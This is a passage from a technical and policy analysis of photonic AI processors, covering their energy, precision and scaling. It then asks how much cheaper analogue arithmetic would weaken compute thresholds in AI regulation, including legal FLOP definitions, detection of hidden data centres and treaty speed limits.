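- An electro-absorption modulator absorbs more or less light depending on the voltage across it.
- A microring is a tiny loop beside the light's path that draws off one wavelength. A voltage or a small heater shifts that wavelength, which changes how much of the beam continues. Each ring acts on a single colour, so many rings can share a path and one detector can add up all the colours.
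- A Mach-Zehnder interferometer splits a beam in two, delays one half and recombines them. With no delay the halves reinforce each other and all the light gets through. With a delay of half a wavelength they cancel, and with a quarter of a wavelength half the light gets through.

*Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) notes that interferometers are easy to reprogram but large, while microrings are compact but sensitive to temperature.

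Brightness cannot be negative, so a weight of −0.3 needs two devices. One transmits 0.2 of the light, the other transmits 0.5, and the processor subtracts the second reading from the first.

### One product from memory to memory

The rack-mounted processor that Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) describe in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* has nine inputs and three outputs. A matrix-vector product passes through it in five steps:

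1. A digital chip sends nine numbers to digital-to-analogue converters (DACs), which turn them into voltages. The DACs produce four billion samples per second and use four samples for each number, so the processor can take in a billion vectors per second.
2. A light source supplies beams of different wavelengths, with a total power of about 11 milliwatts before amplification. Modulators set their brightness to match the voltages.
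3. The beams spread across a grid, where a second set of modulators dims them according to the weights.
4. Photodiodes add up the light at each output, and amplifiers turn the small currents into voltages.
5. Analogue-to-digital converters (ADCs) measure the voltages, and the digital chip rescales the results and stores them.

Meyer and colleagues project a total power of 2.5 watts, most of it for the DACs, ADCs and amplifiers. At a billion vectors per second, the grid performs 27 billion multiply-accumulates, or 54 billion operations, each second, so each operation uses 46 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The light source's 11 milliwatts account for only 0.2 picojoules of that.

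The optical step uses little energy because a modulator that already holds its weight multiplies the light passing through it without switching again, whereas an electronic multiplier has to charge and discharge wires for every multiplication.

Larger grids perform more arithmetic per conversion. An n-by-n grid performs n² multiply-accumulates per vector but needs only 2n conversions, one for each input and output. The nine-by-three grid needs 12 conversions for 27 multiply-accumulates, or about two multiply-accumulates per conversion. A 128-by-128 grid needs 256 conversions for 16,384 multiply-accumulates, or 64 per conversion. This is the main argument that photonic processors will become efficient as they grow.

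The argument leaves out demands that grow with the grid, such as supplying enough light and keeping the weights stable. *On the scaling limits of hypermultiplexed photonic tensor cores* (Morison, Al-Kayed and colleagues, 2026) models a design that splits each wavelength among many paths. With 32 wavelengths and a further two-way split, each detector would receive about one part in 13,000 of the light at its wavelength if the chip had no amplifiers. Optical amplifiers restore the brightness, but they use power and add noise. The chip must also hold every weight at the right setting as the temperature changes. The American company Lightmatter, whose processor has about a million photonic components, uses dedicated circuits to control each one.

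Loading the weights also takes time. Meyer and colleagues need 62 milliseconds to reprogram their grid, long enough for it to process 62 million vectors. They attribute the delay to the control electronics, not the modulators. Still, a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix from a language model would fill the grid about 620,000 times, and loading all of it at that speed would take nearly 11 hours.

Photonic processors also use energy to move data to and from memory. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* acknowledges that moving data takes at least as much energy and time in AI work as the arithmetic does. If data movement accounts for half of a system's energy use, eliminating the energy used for arithmetic would at most halve the total.

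### The price of precision

A digital circuit either gets a bit right or gets it wrong, but an analogue signal always carries some noise. Each extra bit of precision requires the noise to be half as large relative to the signal. Morison and colleagues group the sources of noise by how they change with the amount of light, which determines what an extra bit costs:

- Thermal noise in the receiver stays the same however bright the light is. Twice the light therefore gives one more bit.
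- Shot noise arises because light arrives as separate photons, and it grows with the square root of the brightness. One more bit takes four times the light.
- Flicker in the laser and leakage between neighbouring wavelengths grow in step with the signal, so more light does not help at all.

Converters also become more expensive. In the model, their power doubles with each bit. Morison and colleagues searched for the most efficient design at each level of precision, using components available today. The table gives their results in TOPS (trillion operations per second) per watt and converts them to energy per operation:

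| Effective bits | TOPS per watt | Picojoules per operation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 4.2 |

Going from two bits to six raises the energy 16-fold. These figures cover the analogue core and its converters but not the rest of the computer. They also use a stricter definition of a bit than usual. According to Morison and colleagues, the definition used in most published demonstrations gives about 1.8 bits more for the same noise, so a "six-bit" photonic chip may have only about four bits by the stricter definition.

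Meyer and colleagues measured the same trade-off on real hardware. A single pass through their processor gave an average error of 19.4%. Averaging four passes cut the error to 10.9% but used four times the energy. More averaging could not reduce it below about 3%, mainly because the weights were slightly wrong. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that is easy even for small networks, accuracy was 91% with single passes and 98% with averaging. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it was 72% with averaging.

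Running a photonic chip faster can also reduce its accuracy. In *On-chip 1 TOPS Hyperdimensional Photonic Tensor Core* (2026), a chip sorted iris flowers into species with 93.3% accuracy at up to 30 billion symbols per second on each of four wavelengths. At 60 billion, accuracy fell to 83.3%.

Adding many products at one detector also makes the result harder to digitise, because the sum has a much wider range than each product. The exact sum of 128 products of 8-bit numbers takes 23 bits, and an 8-bit ADC would keep only the top eight. Lightmatter amplifies the signal before the ADC reads it, so that the ADC can detect smaller differences, and then divides the result by the same factor. However, the largest amplified sums may exceed the ADC's range. Lightmatter also gives each block of numbers a shared scale based on its largest member. For example, (0.003, 0.001, 0.002) becomes (1, 0.33,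 0.67) before it enters the analogue circuit, which keeps the values well above the noise.

### Winograd filtering in light

*A Winograd-based Integrated Photonics Accelerator for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Mehrabian, Miscuglio and colleagues, 2019) proposes a photonic chip that uses Winograd's algorithm. Each multiplication takes one microring and photodiodes do the adding, so fewer multiplications mean fewer rings. With F(2×2,3×3), a chip that computes a whole tile at once needs 16 rings for the multiplications instead of 36, which makes it smaller and easier to stabilise. It also needs fewer wavelengths, and the rings described in the paper can separate about 50.

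The saving holds only at equal speed, because a slower direct design could reuse nine rings four times. The Winograd design also needs extra optical devices to transform the data and the outputs.

Only the filter transform is digital, since the chip does it only once per layer. Memristors, which are resistors that keep an analogue setting without power, store the transformed filter with six bits of precision. Sixteen DACs feed in each patch of the image, and ADCs send the results back to off-chip memory. Mehrabian and colleagues assumed a 5 GHz clock, 100 parallel copies of the circuit, and converters and memory fast enough to keep up.

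The researchers simulated the chip rather than building it. They added models of each component's power and noise to TensorFlow, simulated the three-by-three convolutional layers of VGG16, and compared the results with published figures for GPUs and FPGAs (chips with reprogrammable circuits). They concluded that photonics could improve energy efficiency by up to a factor of 1,000.

That figure appears to describe the optical core alone. The paper's charts show the core without its electronics as a separate case, and according to the paper, the converters and data connections use most of the power in the full design. The speed estimate is also uncertain. It assumes nine outputs per clock tick, but F(4×4,3×3), the tile named in the calculation, produces 16, and a patch small enough for 16 DACs produces four. The rate for each copy of the circuit, stated as 45 billion outputs per second, could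 therefore be between 20 and 80 billion.

Winograd's transforms also require more analogue precision than direct convolution. In F(2×2,3×3), each transformed value adds or subtracts four pixels, so it can be up to four times as large as any one of them. To fit these values into the same range of brightness, the chip must scale everything down by four, which loses two bits of precision. In Morison and colleagues' model, two extra bits multiply the energy per operation by 2.8 to 5.8, which outweighs the 2.25-fold reduction in multiplications. Their model describes a different kind of chip, however, and a designer could accept some clipping because real images rarely reach the extremes. The problem would be much worse for F(4×4,3×3), whose transformed values can be up to 100 times as large as a pixel.

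Mehrabian and colleagues simulated how noise affects accuracy. Adding 0.1% noise to the network's outputs during training lowered accuracy by about two percentage points but made the network more tolerant of noise later. Noise in the weights was far more harmful. Even a tiny amount during training could reduce accuracy to about 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes.

### Processors that exist

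Two companies described large photonic processors in *Nature* in April 2025. *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration*, by Ahmed, Baghdadi and colleagues, describes Lightmatter's, which combines four 128-by-128 photonic cores with electronic control chips. It performs 65.5 trillion operations per second on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light, so light is 2% of the total. It ran ResNet, the language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games. Liu and colleagues report that, without retraining, it kept 97.8% of the accuracy that ResNet-18 reaches on CIFAR-10 with 32-bit digital arithmetic.

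The second processor, by Lightelligence, is designed for low delay. *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and colleagues, 2025) reports using it for Ising problems, which involve finding the best combination of many yes-or-no choices. Liu and colleagues, who work for the company, report that it multiplies a vector by a 64-by-64 matrix in 3 nanoseconds with an average precision of 7.61 bits. That is about 2.7 TOPS if it starts a new product every 3 nanoseconds. They say it solves Ising problems about 100 times faster than commercial GPUs, but they do not give its power use.

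Microsoft's analogue optical computer avoids most conversions between digital and analogue signals. The computer, described in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025), sends light from 16 tiny LEDs through a grid of adjustable pixels to 16 detectors. Analogue circuits process the result and feed it back to the LEDs, and each loop takes about 20 nanoseconds. An ADC reads the signal only after it settles, which takes about nine loops. This design suits networks that apply the same layer repeatedly.

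Kalinin and colleagues built a machine that holds 256 weights at a time, with 9-bit precision. It classified handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, but a digital computer first reduced each picture's 784 pixels to 16 numbers, using 12,544 weights. They project that a future machine with 100 million weights, about 390,000 times as many as the current one holds, would reach 500 TOPS per watt, over 100 times the efficiency of a GPU.

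The newest results vary widely. *LightIN* describes a programmable chip that multiplies four-by-four matrices at 1.92 TOPS and uses 1.875 picojoules per multiply-accumulate. A full product therefore takes 30 picojoules, less than four for each of its eight inputs and outputs, so the figure may not include the energy used by fast converters.

Zhou, Xue and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for photonics in *Homodyne Photonic Tensor Processor exceeds 1,000-TOPS*. Their chip encodes inputs and weights as streams of light. Where two beams meet, a detector measures their product through interference and adds up the results over time. The number of modulators therefore grows with n instead of n², and the chip does not need to store weights. They report 1,000 to 6,000 TOPS at six bits and tested the system with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. They also say that sharing the converters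 among many products would allow 330 TOPS per watt.

The table compares these systems with NVIDIA's H200 GPU. Meyer and colleagues cite a speed of 3,958 TOPS for it, but that counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips, so the table uses half:

| System | TOPS | Precision | Task | Picojoules per operation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter | 65.5 | 16-bit, shared scales | ResNet, BERT, Atari | 1.2 | Built processor |
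| Lightelligence | About 2.7 | 7.61 bits | Ising problems | Not given | Built processor |
| Kalinin and colleagues | 0.026 | 9-bit weights | Small images, optimisation | 0.002 | Projection for a far larger machine |
| Meyer and colleagues | 0.054 | 11% to 19% error | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 46 | Built processor, projected power |
| *LightIN* | 1.92 | 6.22 bits | Image recognition | 0.94 | Built chip, may exclude converters |
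| Zhou and colleagues | 1,000 to 6,000 | 6 bits | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.003 | Efficiency that the design would allow |
| NVIDIA H200 | 1,979 | 8 bits | General | 0.35 | Peak speed at 700 watts |

In the news report *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, Dumé (2025) wrote that the Lightmatter and Lightelligence chips match existing electronic chips in raw performance. Lightmatter's processor does not match NVIDIA's H200, which is about 30 times as fast and uses less than a third of the energy per operation. At 16-bit precision the H200 runs at half that speed, but Lightmatter's processor still uses 1.7 times as much energy per operation as the H200. NVIDIA has since released more efficient chips.

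Only the projections beat the GPU. They could prove right, because larger cores make better use of their converters. But Zhou and colleagues' figure is more than 1,000 times better than that of the best six-bit design in Morison and colleagues' model. The two chips work differently, so the model does not refute the claim. Morison and colleagues also note that researchers have not agreed on which power to include, and that some published speeds assume all paths run at once, although the experiments used only one pair of modulators at a time. A wall-socket measurement of a complete system running a full-sized model would be much stronger evidence than any of these projections.

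Lightmatter has changed direction and now presents its processor as research for the future. It says it is now "fully committed" to connecting chips with light. Photonics may therefore be used to move data in AI data centres before it is used for multiplication there.

### Training with light

All the processors above ran networks that a digital computer had already trained. Training is harder for analogue hardware because the weights change after every batch. Slow weight loading then becomes a bottleneck, and many of the changes are too small for a six-bit device to represent, since each weight can take only 64 values.

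Training on the chip itself lets the network learn to work around the chip's defects. In a method that *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) credits to Hughes and colleagues, the chip sends the error signal, as light, backwards through the same optical circuit. Measuring the brightness where this light interferes with the forward signal shows how each device should change, so the gradients don't have to be calculated digitally.

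*Fully analog end-to-end online training with real-time adaptibility on integrated photonic platform* (2025) cites two later experiments. In 2023, Pai and colleagues used the backward-light method to train a three-layer network on a silicon chip with four optical channels. In 2024, Xue and colleagues avoided the backward pass by sending the error forward through the same optics, and trained optical networks with up to millions of parameters.

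Most other work is on a similar or smaller scale. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* reports training on images of 112 by 112 pixels, with a chip that can change its weights 60 billion times per second. That speed suggests that slow weight loading can be solved. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) describes a network of 1,796 parameters that read MNIST digits with 94.49% accuracy. A digital computer did most of the training, and the final adjustments ran on a simulation of a chip that has not yet been built.

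The largest experiment by far, in Wang, Müller and colleagues' *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures* (2024), used light to help train a transformer with 1.07 billion parameters. The experiment used direct feedback alignment, which multiplies the final error by a fixed random matrix and sends the result to every layer at once. The layers gradually adapt so that this random feedback becomes useful. Ordinary training instead passes the error back through the layers one at a time, multiplying it by each layer's weights.

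A random matrix is easy to make with light. An array of tiny mirrors imprints the error on a laser beam, a material scatters the beam in all directions, and a camera records the resulting pattern. The material acts as a matrix with up to a million columns and two million rows. Its structure fixes the matrix entries, so they don't need to be stored in memory. At full size, the device performs the equivalent of 1,500 TOPS on less than 30 watts.

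But nobody can choose the numbers in that matrix, so a GPU still had to run the forward pass, calculate the weight updates and pass the error along within each block of layers. The language model also needed a far smaller matrix than the device can handle, which cut the device's speed from 1,500 TOPS to 0.006. Each multiplication took four passes through the optics, because the mirrors can only be on or off and the camera records only brightness.

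The model trained for two rounds on about 1.2 million tokens of film dialogue and processed only 24 tokens at a time. Training took about 20 hours, compared with two hours for ordinary training on the GPU alone. The text the model generated often lacked logical connections. During computation, the GPU and its host computer drew 474 watts, and the optical device drew 27 watts.

The method did better on very large, simple networks. For one with 100 layers of 4,200 units, ordinary training used 26.1 joules per example, random feedback on the GPU 21.6, and random feedback with light 19.6. Less than a third of the saving therefore came from using light, and the rest from changing the algorithm. Wang and colleagues note that random feedback generally gives worse results than ordinary training for the same amount of GPU compute.

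The shortcut 6·P·D gives a training compute of about 1.5 × 10^16 FLOP for the language model. If the program reprocessed each token at all 24 positions, the total could be as high as 3.7 × 10^17, but 10^25 is still 27 million times larger. The optical device performed at most 4.3 × 10^14 operations in those 20 hours, so a 10^25 run would need about 23 billion times as many.

Raw speed is a smaller obstacle than it appears from these numbers, since ten thousand of Lightmatter's processors running at full speed would perform 10^25 operations in about 177 days. But Lightmatter reports only inference on them, and no published experiment shows that a large language model can be trained with arithmetic that noisy.

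## What cheaper arithmetic does to a threshold

A photonic processor that used a thousandth of the energy would not change a training run's operation count. But regulators use the count only as a proxy for things that are harder to measure: the model's likely capability, the developer's wealth, and whether outsiders could notice the run. Today these go together because 10^25 operations require thousands of expensive chips in a large building. If arithmetic became much cheaper, the count would no longer indicate all three.

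### The case for compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) link compute to risk through a chain of correlations. More training compute lowers a model's loss (its prediction error), a lower loss usually brings more capabilities, and more capabilities usually bring more risk. Because none of these correlations is perfect, Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

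They still recommend it, for much the same reasons as Erben and colleagues: developers can estimate it early, outsiders can check it, and its cost keeps small companies below the threshold. They also argue that it is hard to game because, with a given network design and training method, cutting the compute also reduces the model's capabilities.

Because the proxy is crude, Heim and Koessler would use it only to select models for closer inspection. Tests of those models' abilities would then determine which safety measures their developers must take. Heim and Koessler compare this approach to the EU's Digital Services Act, which uses a simple threshold of 45 million monthly users to identify the online platforms that must assess their risks.

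Cheaper operations affect the link to capability less than they affect the others. Heim and Koessler point out that getting more compute for the same money does not change how much compute a given capability requires. A multiplication that uses a thousandth of a picojoule contributes as much to training as one that uses a whole picojoule, if its result is accurate enough.

That condition matters for analogue hardware. Erben and colleagues report that models trained with 32-bit numbers perform only marginally better than models trained with 16-bit ones and the same operation count. But the noise in today's photonic processors is much larger than 16-bit rounding error. If this noise made training less effective, 10^25 photonic operations would produce a weaker model than 10^25 digital ones, and the count would overstate the model's capabilities. A regulator would then inspect some models unnecessarily,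 which is a less serious error than missing a dangerous one.

### Energy and price

NVIDIA's H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision and draws 700 watts:

```
Energy per operation:     700 / (989 × 10^12)         =  0.71 picojoules
Energy for 10^25 FLOP:    10^25 × 0.71 × 10^-12 J     =  7.1 × 10^12 J,  or about 2 GWh
With a thousandfold gain:                                about 2 MWh
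```

Two megawatt-hours is about a fifth of what an average American household uses in a year. A real run needs more energy than calculated. Today, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 GWh at 40% utilisation, allowing 1 kilowatt per chip to cover servers and cooling.

The thousandfold gain is hypothetical. The H100 performs about 1.4 trillion operations per second per watt (TOPS/W), so the gain would require about 1,400 TOPS/W. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (2025) reports 0.81 TOPS/W for Lightmatter's processor and at most 15 for banks of microrings, the most efficient photonic design in its comparison. The gain would also have to cover the whole system, including data movement.

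Even a thousandfold gain in energy efficiency alone would make little difference to who can afford a training run. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, based on renting H100s for $1.80 an hour. In that hour, a chip and its share of the servers and cooling use about 1 kilowatt-hour, which costs around 10 cents at a typical industrial price. Electricity is therefore about 6% of the rent, and the rest pays mainly for the hardware. Eliminating the electricity cost would reduce the $7 million to about $6.6 million.

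More developers could afford the run only if photonic hardware were also cheaper to buy per operation, and there is no good public evidence on that. If the total cost per operation on photonic hardware fell a thousandfold, 10^25 FLOP would cost about $7,000. Ordinary chips are also getting cheaper per operation, but more slowly. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that operations per dollar double every 2.1 years on machine-learning GPUs. At that rate, a thousandfold gain would take about 21 years.

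Energy efficiency may matter more to the largest developers, who can run only as many chips as their power supply allows. A thousandfold gain in efficiency would allow a thousand times as many operations on a fixed 100-megawatt connection. Models trained with that gain would use far more operations and would probably be more capable, so a threshold on total operations would still apply to them.

### Whether outsiders would notice

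Power use and cooling equipment help outsiders find large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, analyse how well this works for facilities of different sizes. The table applies their descriptions, which are for H100s, to more efficient hardware with the same power draw. The facility in each row can perform 10^25 FLOP in about a month, and the first one has 10,000 H100s:

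| Gain in efficiency | Power draw | What outsiders might see |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for a building of this size |
| 10 times | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 times | 100 kW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |
| 1,000 times | 10 kW | Nothing distinctive; the load of a powerful electric shower |

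Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A data centre using around 100 kilowatts would not stand out in electricity records either, because millions of commercial customers use about that much.

A tenfold gain, which is far more plausible than a thousandfold one, would therefore be enough to hide a month-long 10^25 FLOP run from satellites. Hiding a month-long 10^26 FLOP run would require a hundredfold gain. Even with today's chips, a developer could use a facility a tenth of the size by training for ten months instead of one.

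Outsiders can also get information from sources such as cloud companies, sales records and whistleblowers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. This tracking is possible because only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips and their memory. Photonic processors might come from other factories, and regulators might then have to identify and monitor a second supply chain.

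Hidden training runs are a limited problem for the laws now in force. These laws rely mainly on developers to report their own models, and a company that sells a powerful model can hardly keep it secret. Hidden runs matter more for a ban or an international agreement, where the main concern is a developer who intends to cheat.

### Analogue operations and the legal definitions

Photonic operations also might not legally count toward a FLOP-based threshold. Between the converters, a photonic processor works with the brightness of light, which is neither an integer nor a floating-point number. The values become digital again only after the multiplication and addition are complete.

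The EU's definition covers operations "involving floating-point numbers", and California's refers to "integer or floating-point operations". Read literally, both would leave out the optical arithmetic and count only the digital steps around it. A 128-by-128 grid performs 32,768 operations on each vector, but only 256 numbers enter or leave it. If each of those numbers counted as one operation, and the grid did all the arithmetic, a run with a nominal count of 10^25 would have a legal count of about 7.8 × 10^22, below even the EU's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models.

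This reading would undermine one of Heim and Koessler's main arguments, that developers can't reduce the count without making the model less capable. Developers could reduce it just by moving the same calculation to a different kind of chip.

But the wording also supports a broader reading. Article 51 refers to computation "measured in floating point operations", and the California law to "a quantity of computing power". Both phrases can treat the operation as a unit of measurement, like horsepower. An analogue multiplication would then count as the digital operations it replaces. The EU's word "involving" is also broad enough to cover an optical product whose inputs and outputs are stored as floating-point numbers.

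The purpose of the laws supports the same conclusion. The thresholds are meant to identify capable models, and doing the multiplications on photonic hardware doesn't make a model less capable. EU courts interpret legislation in light of its purpose as well as its wording, so they would probably reject the literal reading. California courts usually consider purpose only when the wording is ambiguous. "A quantity of computing power" arguably is ambiguous, but the result there is less certain. Even if the literal reading prevailed in the EU, the European Commission could still classify a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of parameters or users.

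Clearer drafting would avoid the dispute. Heim and Koessler advise the EU to write "operations" without specifying a type. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, proposes a more detailed rule in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The rule counts either the equivalent number of 16-bit floating-point operations or the total number in the format used, whichever is higher. A regulator could use the word "equivalent" as a basis for counting analogue arithmetic, although the draft does not explain how to convert it.

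Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, describe a similar gap for neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain and often communicate through brief pulses called spikes. They conclude that compute thresholds are "inapplicable" to such chips and might miss powerful systems. Their main example, IBM's NorthPole, is weak evidence for this. It ran a language model with three billion parameters using 4-bit integers, but a regulator can count integer operations, and the model had already been trained before the test.

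The argument is stronger for networks that learn through spikes, because there may be no textbook calculation to compare them with. A photonic matrix product always has a textbook calculation, so its nominal operation count is the same as on electronic hardware.

### Peak performance of an analogue chip

The European Commission's hardware-based method multiplies chip time by utilisation and by the "peak theoretical performance" of "GPUs or other hardware units". A photonic processor qualifies as another hardware unit, but it may have several peak speeds. Meyer and colleagues' nine-by-three grid illustrates the problem:

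| Basis | Billion operations per second |
|---|---|
| Every converter sample treated as a new input | 216 |
| Four samples for each number, as in the experiment | 54 |
| Four passes averaged to reduce noise | 13.5 |

The highest figure is 16 times the lowest. The choice of figure would not matter if the developer measured utilisation against the same peak, but it matters a great deal if they assume 50% utilisation, as the Commission does in its examples. Repeating a pass to reduce noise resembles recomputing discarded results, which the Commission lets developers leave out. By that logic, the four averaged passes should count as one.

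Mixed systems create another difficulty. For a run on several kinds of hardware, the Commission's formula uses an average peak speed, weighted by the number of units of each kind. It also uses an average utilisation but does not specify the weights. Suppose a developer combines a GPU that has a peak of 100 trillion FLOP/s and runs at 40% utilisation with an optical device like Wang and colleagues', which had a peak of 1,500 trillion operations per second but achieved almost none of it. Together they perform about 40 trillion operations per second. With simple averages, the formula gives eight times as many:

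```
2 units × 800 trillion × 20%  =  320 trillion operations per second
```

Calculating each kind of hardware separately avoids the error. So does the architecture-based method, which does not need a peak speed at all.

### Limits on total operations and limits on speed

The EU, California, New York and Illinois set thresholds on total operations. Several proposed international agreements would also limit the speed of a chip cluster, in FLOP/s. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) explains that the total indicates what a model may be able to do, while the speed indicates what a cluster could train.

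Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in four proposals, including *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025):

| Proposal | Total needing a licence or monitoring (FLOP) | Total banned (FLOP) | Speed needing a licence or monitoring (FLOP/s) | Speed banned (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^16 (16 H100s) | None |
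| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None | 10^25 | None | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^17 | 10^19 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^18 | 10^20 |

The speed limits make the caps on total compute easier to enforce, because a slow cluster needs a long time to reach a large total. The fastest cluster allowed without a licence would take 116 days at full speed to perform 10^25 operations under *Keep the Future Human*, and just over three years under *A Narrow Path*. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24.

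New hardware affects limits on computing speed more than limits on total training compute. A regulator can calculate the total from the model's design and the amount of training data, without knowing which chip was used, but a speed limit requires a rating for each type of hardware. Zhou and colleagues report up to 6,000 TOPS at six bits for their photonic chip. By speed alone, that equals about six H100s, but Scher and colleagues also define an H100-equivalent by speed multiplied by the number of bits, which makes the same chip equal to 2.3. Exceeding the 16-H100 limit would take three such chips by the first measure and eight by the second.

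A high peak speed can also be misleading, as it was for Wang and colleagues' optical device. Al Ramiah and colleagues recognise that memory speed and the connections between chips can prevent a cluster from using its full speed. They would use these measures for secondary checks, because the measures are too complex for a simple trigger. Scher and colleagues also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. That limit should hold up better than the speed limit, since a large model's weights need storage even if photonic hardware does the arithmetic.

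Fast algorithms also weaken limits on computing speed, because a cluster that uses Winograd's or Strassen's method can finish the same training run sooner without exceeding its rated speed. A compute total based on the nominal operation count would not change.

Price affects where a speed limit can reasonably be set. Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly because they cost about $500,000 in 2025, too much for nearly all hobbyists. If the same speed cost $500, the limit would apply to more private computers than anyone could realistically monitor.

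The draft would address part of this problem by restricting research into more efficient AI chips, because a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to conceal. But it defines AI chips as a subset of chips made with a 28-nanometre process or a more advanced one. Optical components are much larger than transistors, so manufacturers can make them with older equipment, and a purely photonic chip might fall outside the definition.

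A limit on total operations keeps its meaning under all these changes but may become harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden facilities to fail before the other parts of an agreement do.

### Cheap operations and ordinary models

If operations became very cheap, many more models would exceed 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the rules would then burden startups and academics, and that oversight would cost regulators more. Operations could become that cheap without photonics. If the number of operations per dollar keeps doubling every 2.1 years, the training run that cost $7 million in 2024 will cost less than $1 million by about 2030.

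One response is to raise the threshold, and the AI Act appears to support this, since it lists "increased hardware efficiency" as a reason to amend it. Heim and Koessler think this phrase is ambiguous and may reflect a misunderstanding. More efficient hardware lets more developers train models above the threshold, but it does not make a model trained with 10^25 operations any safer. Raising the threshold would reduce the regulatory burden but expose society to more risk.

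Whether that is a good trade depends on what the threshold is for. If it marks a level of danger, the fall in price is no reason to move it. More models would be regulated because more developers could build dangerous ones. If it is meant to identify the leading models of the day, it should rise as their training compute grows. The EU's definition is closer to the second aim, because it describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If the leading models used 10^28 operations, one trained with 10^25 would hardly fit that description.

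Some of the additional models would also be narrow. If operations were cheap enough, a company could use 10^25 of them to train a weather forecaster or a speech recogniser. The EU's rules already exclude models without general abilities. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that the European Commission acknowledges compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The American laws likewise cover only general-purpose models.

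Cheaper arithmetic would widen the difference between the burdens that American and EU rules place on small developers. The American revenue test exempts small companies from the heaviest duties whatever compute costs, but the EU has no such test. A startup that trained a general-purpose model with 10^25 operations for $7,000 would have the same duties in the EU as a company that had spent $7 million.

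## How the error compares with other weaknesses of compute thresholds

Fast algorithms and photonic chips are among the smaller reasons an operation count can be a poor measure of a model's capability. Over the past decade, developers have reached the same capability with far fewer operations by improving their network designs, training data and training methods. Those savings accumulate, and a nominal count does not correct for them.

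### Same function or same capability

Winograd's and Strassen's algorithms change how a computer evaluates a function without changing the function. A saving can be tested for this property by running the old and new programs with identical weights on the same input. If the outputs agree apart from rounding, the saving is purely arithmetic, and a nominal count corrects for it.

Better training recipes lower the nominal FLOP count as well as the executed count. Suppose a developer trains a language model with 100 billion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens, which takes about 10^25 FLOP by the approximation 6 × parameters × tokens. A competitor then filters out repetitive and low-quality text, trains a network of the same size on half as many tokens, and gets an equally capable model for 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Both counts fall by half, because even textbook matrix multiplication would need only half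 as many operations. The regulator therefore can't correct for the better recipe by using the nominal count.

Changes to the network's design usually work the same way. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so it needs far fewer operations than a dense model with as many parameters, but it is a different model with different outputs. BitNet's one-bit weights are another such change.

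The two kinds of saving also have different limits. Winograd's theorem sets a minimum number of multiplications for a convolution, and rounding error limits how many levels of Strassen's method a developer can use. Nobody knows of a comparable minimum for the training that a given capability requires. Children learn to speak from well under a billion words, while large language models train on trillions, so training may still become much more efficient.

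A developer who saves arithmetic may spend the saved chip time on more training. The model's nominal FLOP count then rises, and a threshold based on that count still works as intended.

### One-off factors and yearly gains

The standard historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data, to more than 200 results on standard tests of text prediction from 2012 to 2023. Their version let each parameter and token become more effective every year. They found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months).

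The table compares that rate with the savings from fast arithmetic. The three-year column assumes that each yearly rate holds steady, and the last two rows use a 2025 study discussed below:

| Source of the saving | Reduction in operations | After three years | Does a nominal count correct for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd's 1968 identity | None | None | Nothing to correct |
| Strassen, one level | 1.14 times, once | 1.14 times | Yes |
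| Strassen, two levels | 1.30 times, once | 1.30 times | Yes |
| Winograd filtering, most image networks | 1 to 1.7 times, once | 1 to 1.7 times | Yes |
| Winograd filtering, extreme case | About 3 times, once | About 3 times | Yes |
| Better recipes, central estimate (Ho and colleagues) | 2.8 times a year | 23 times | No |
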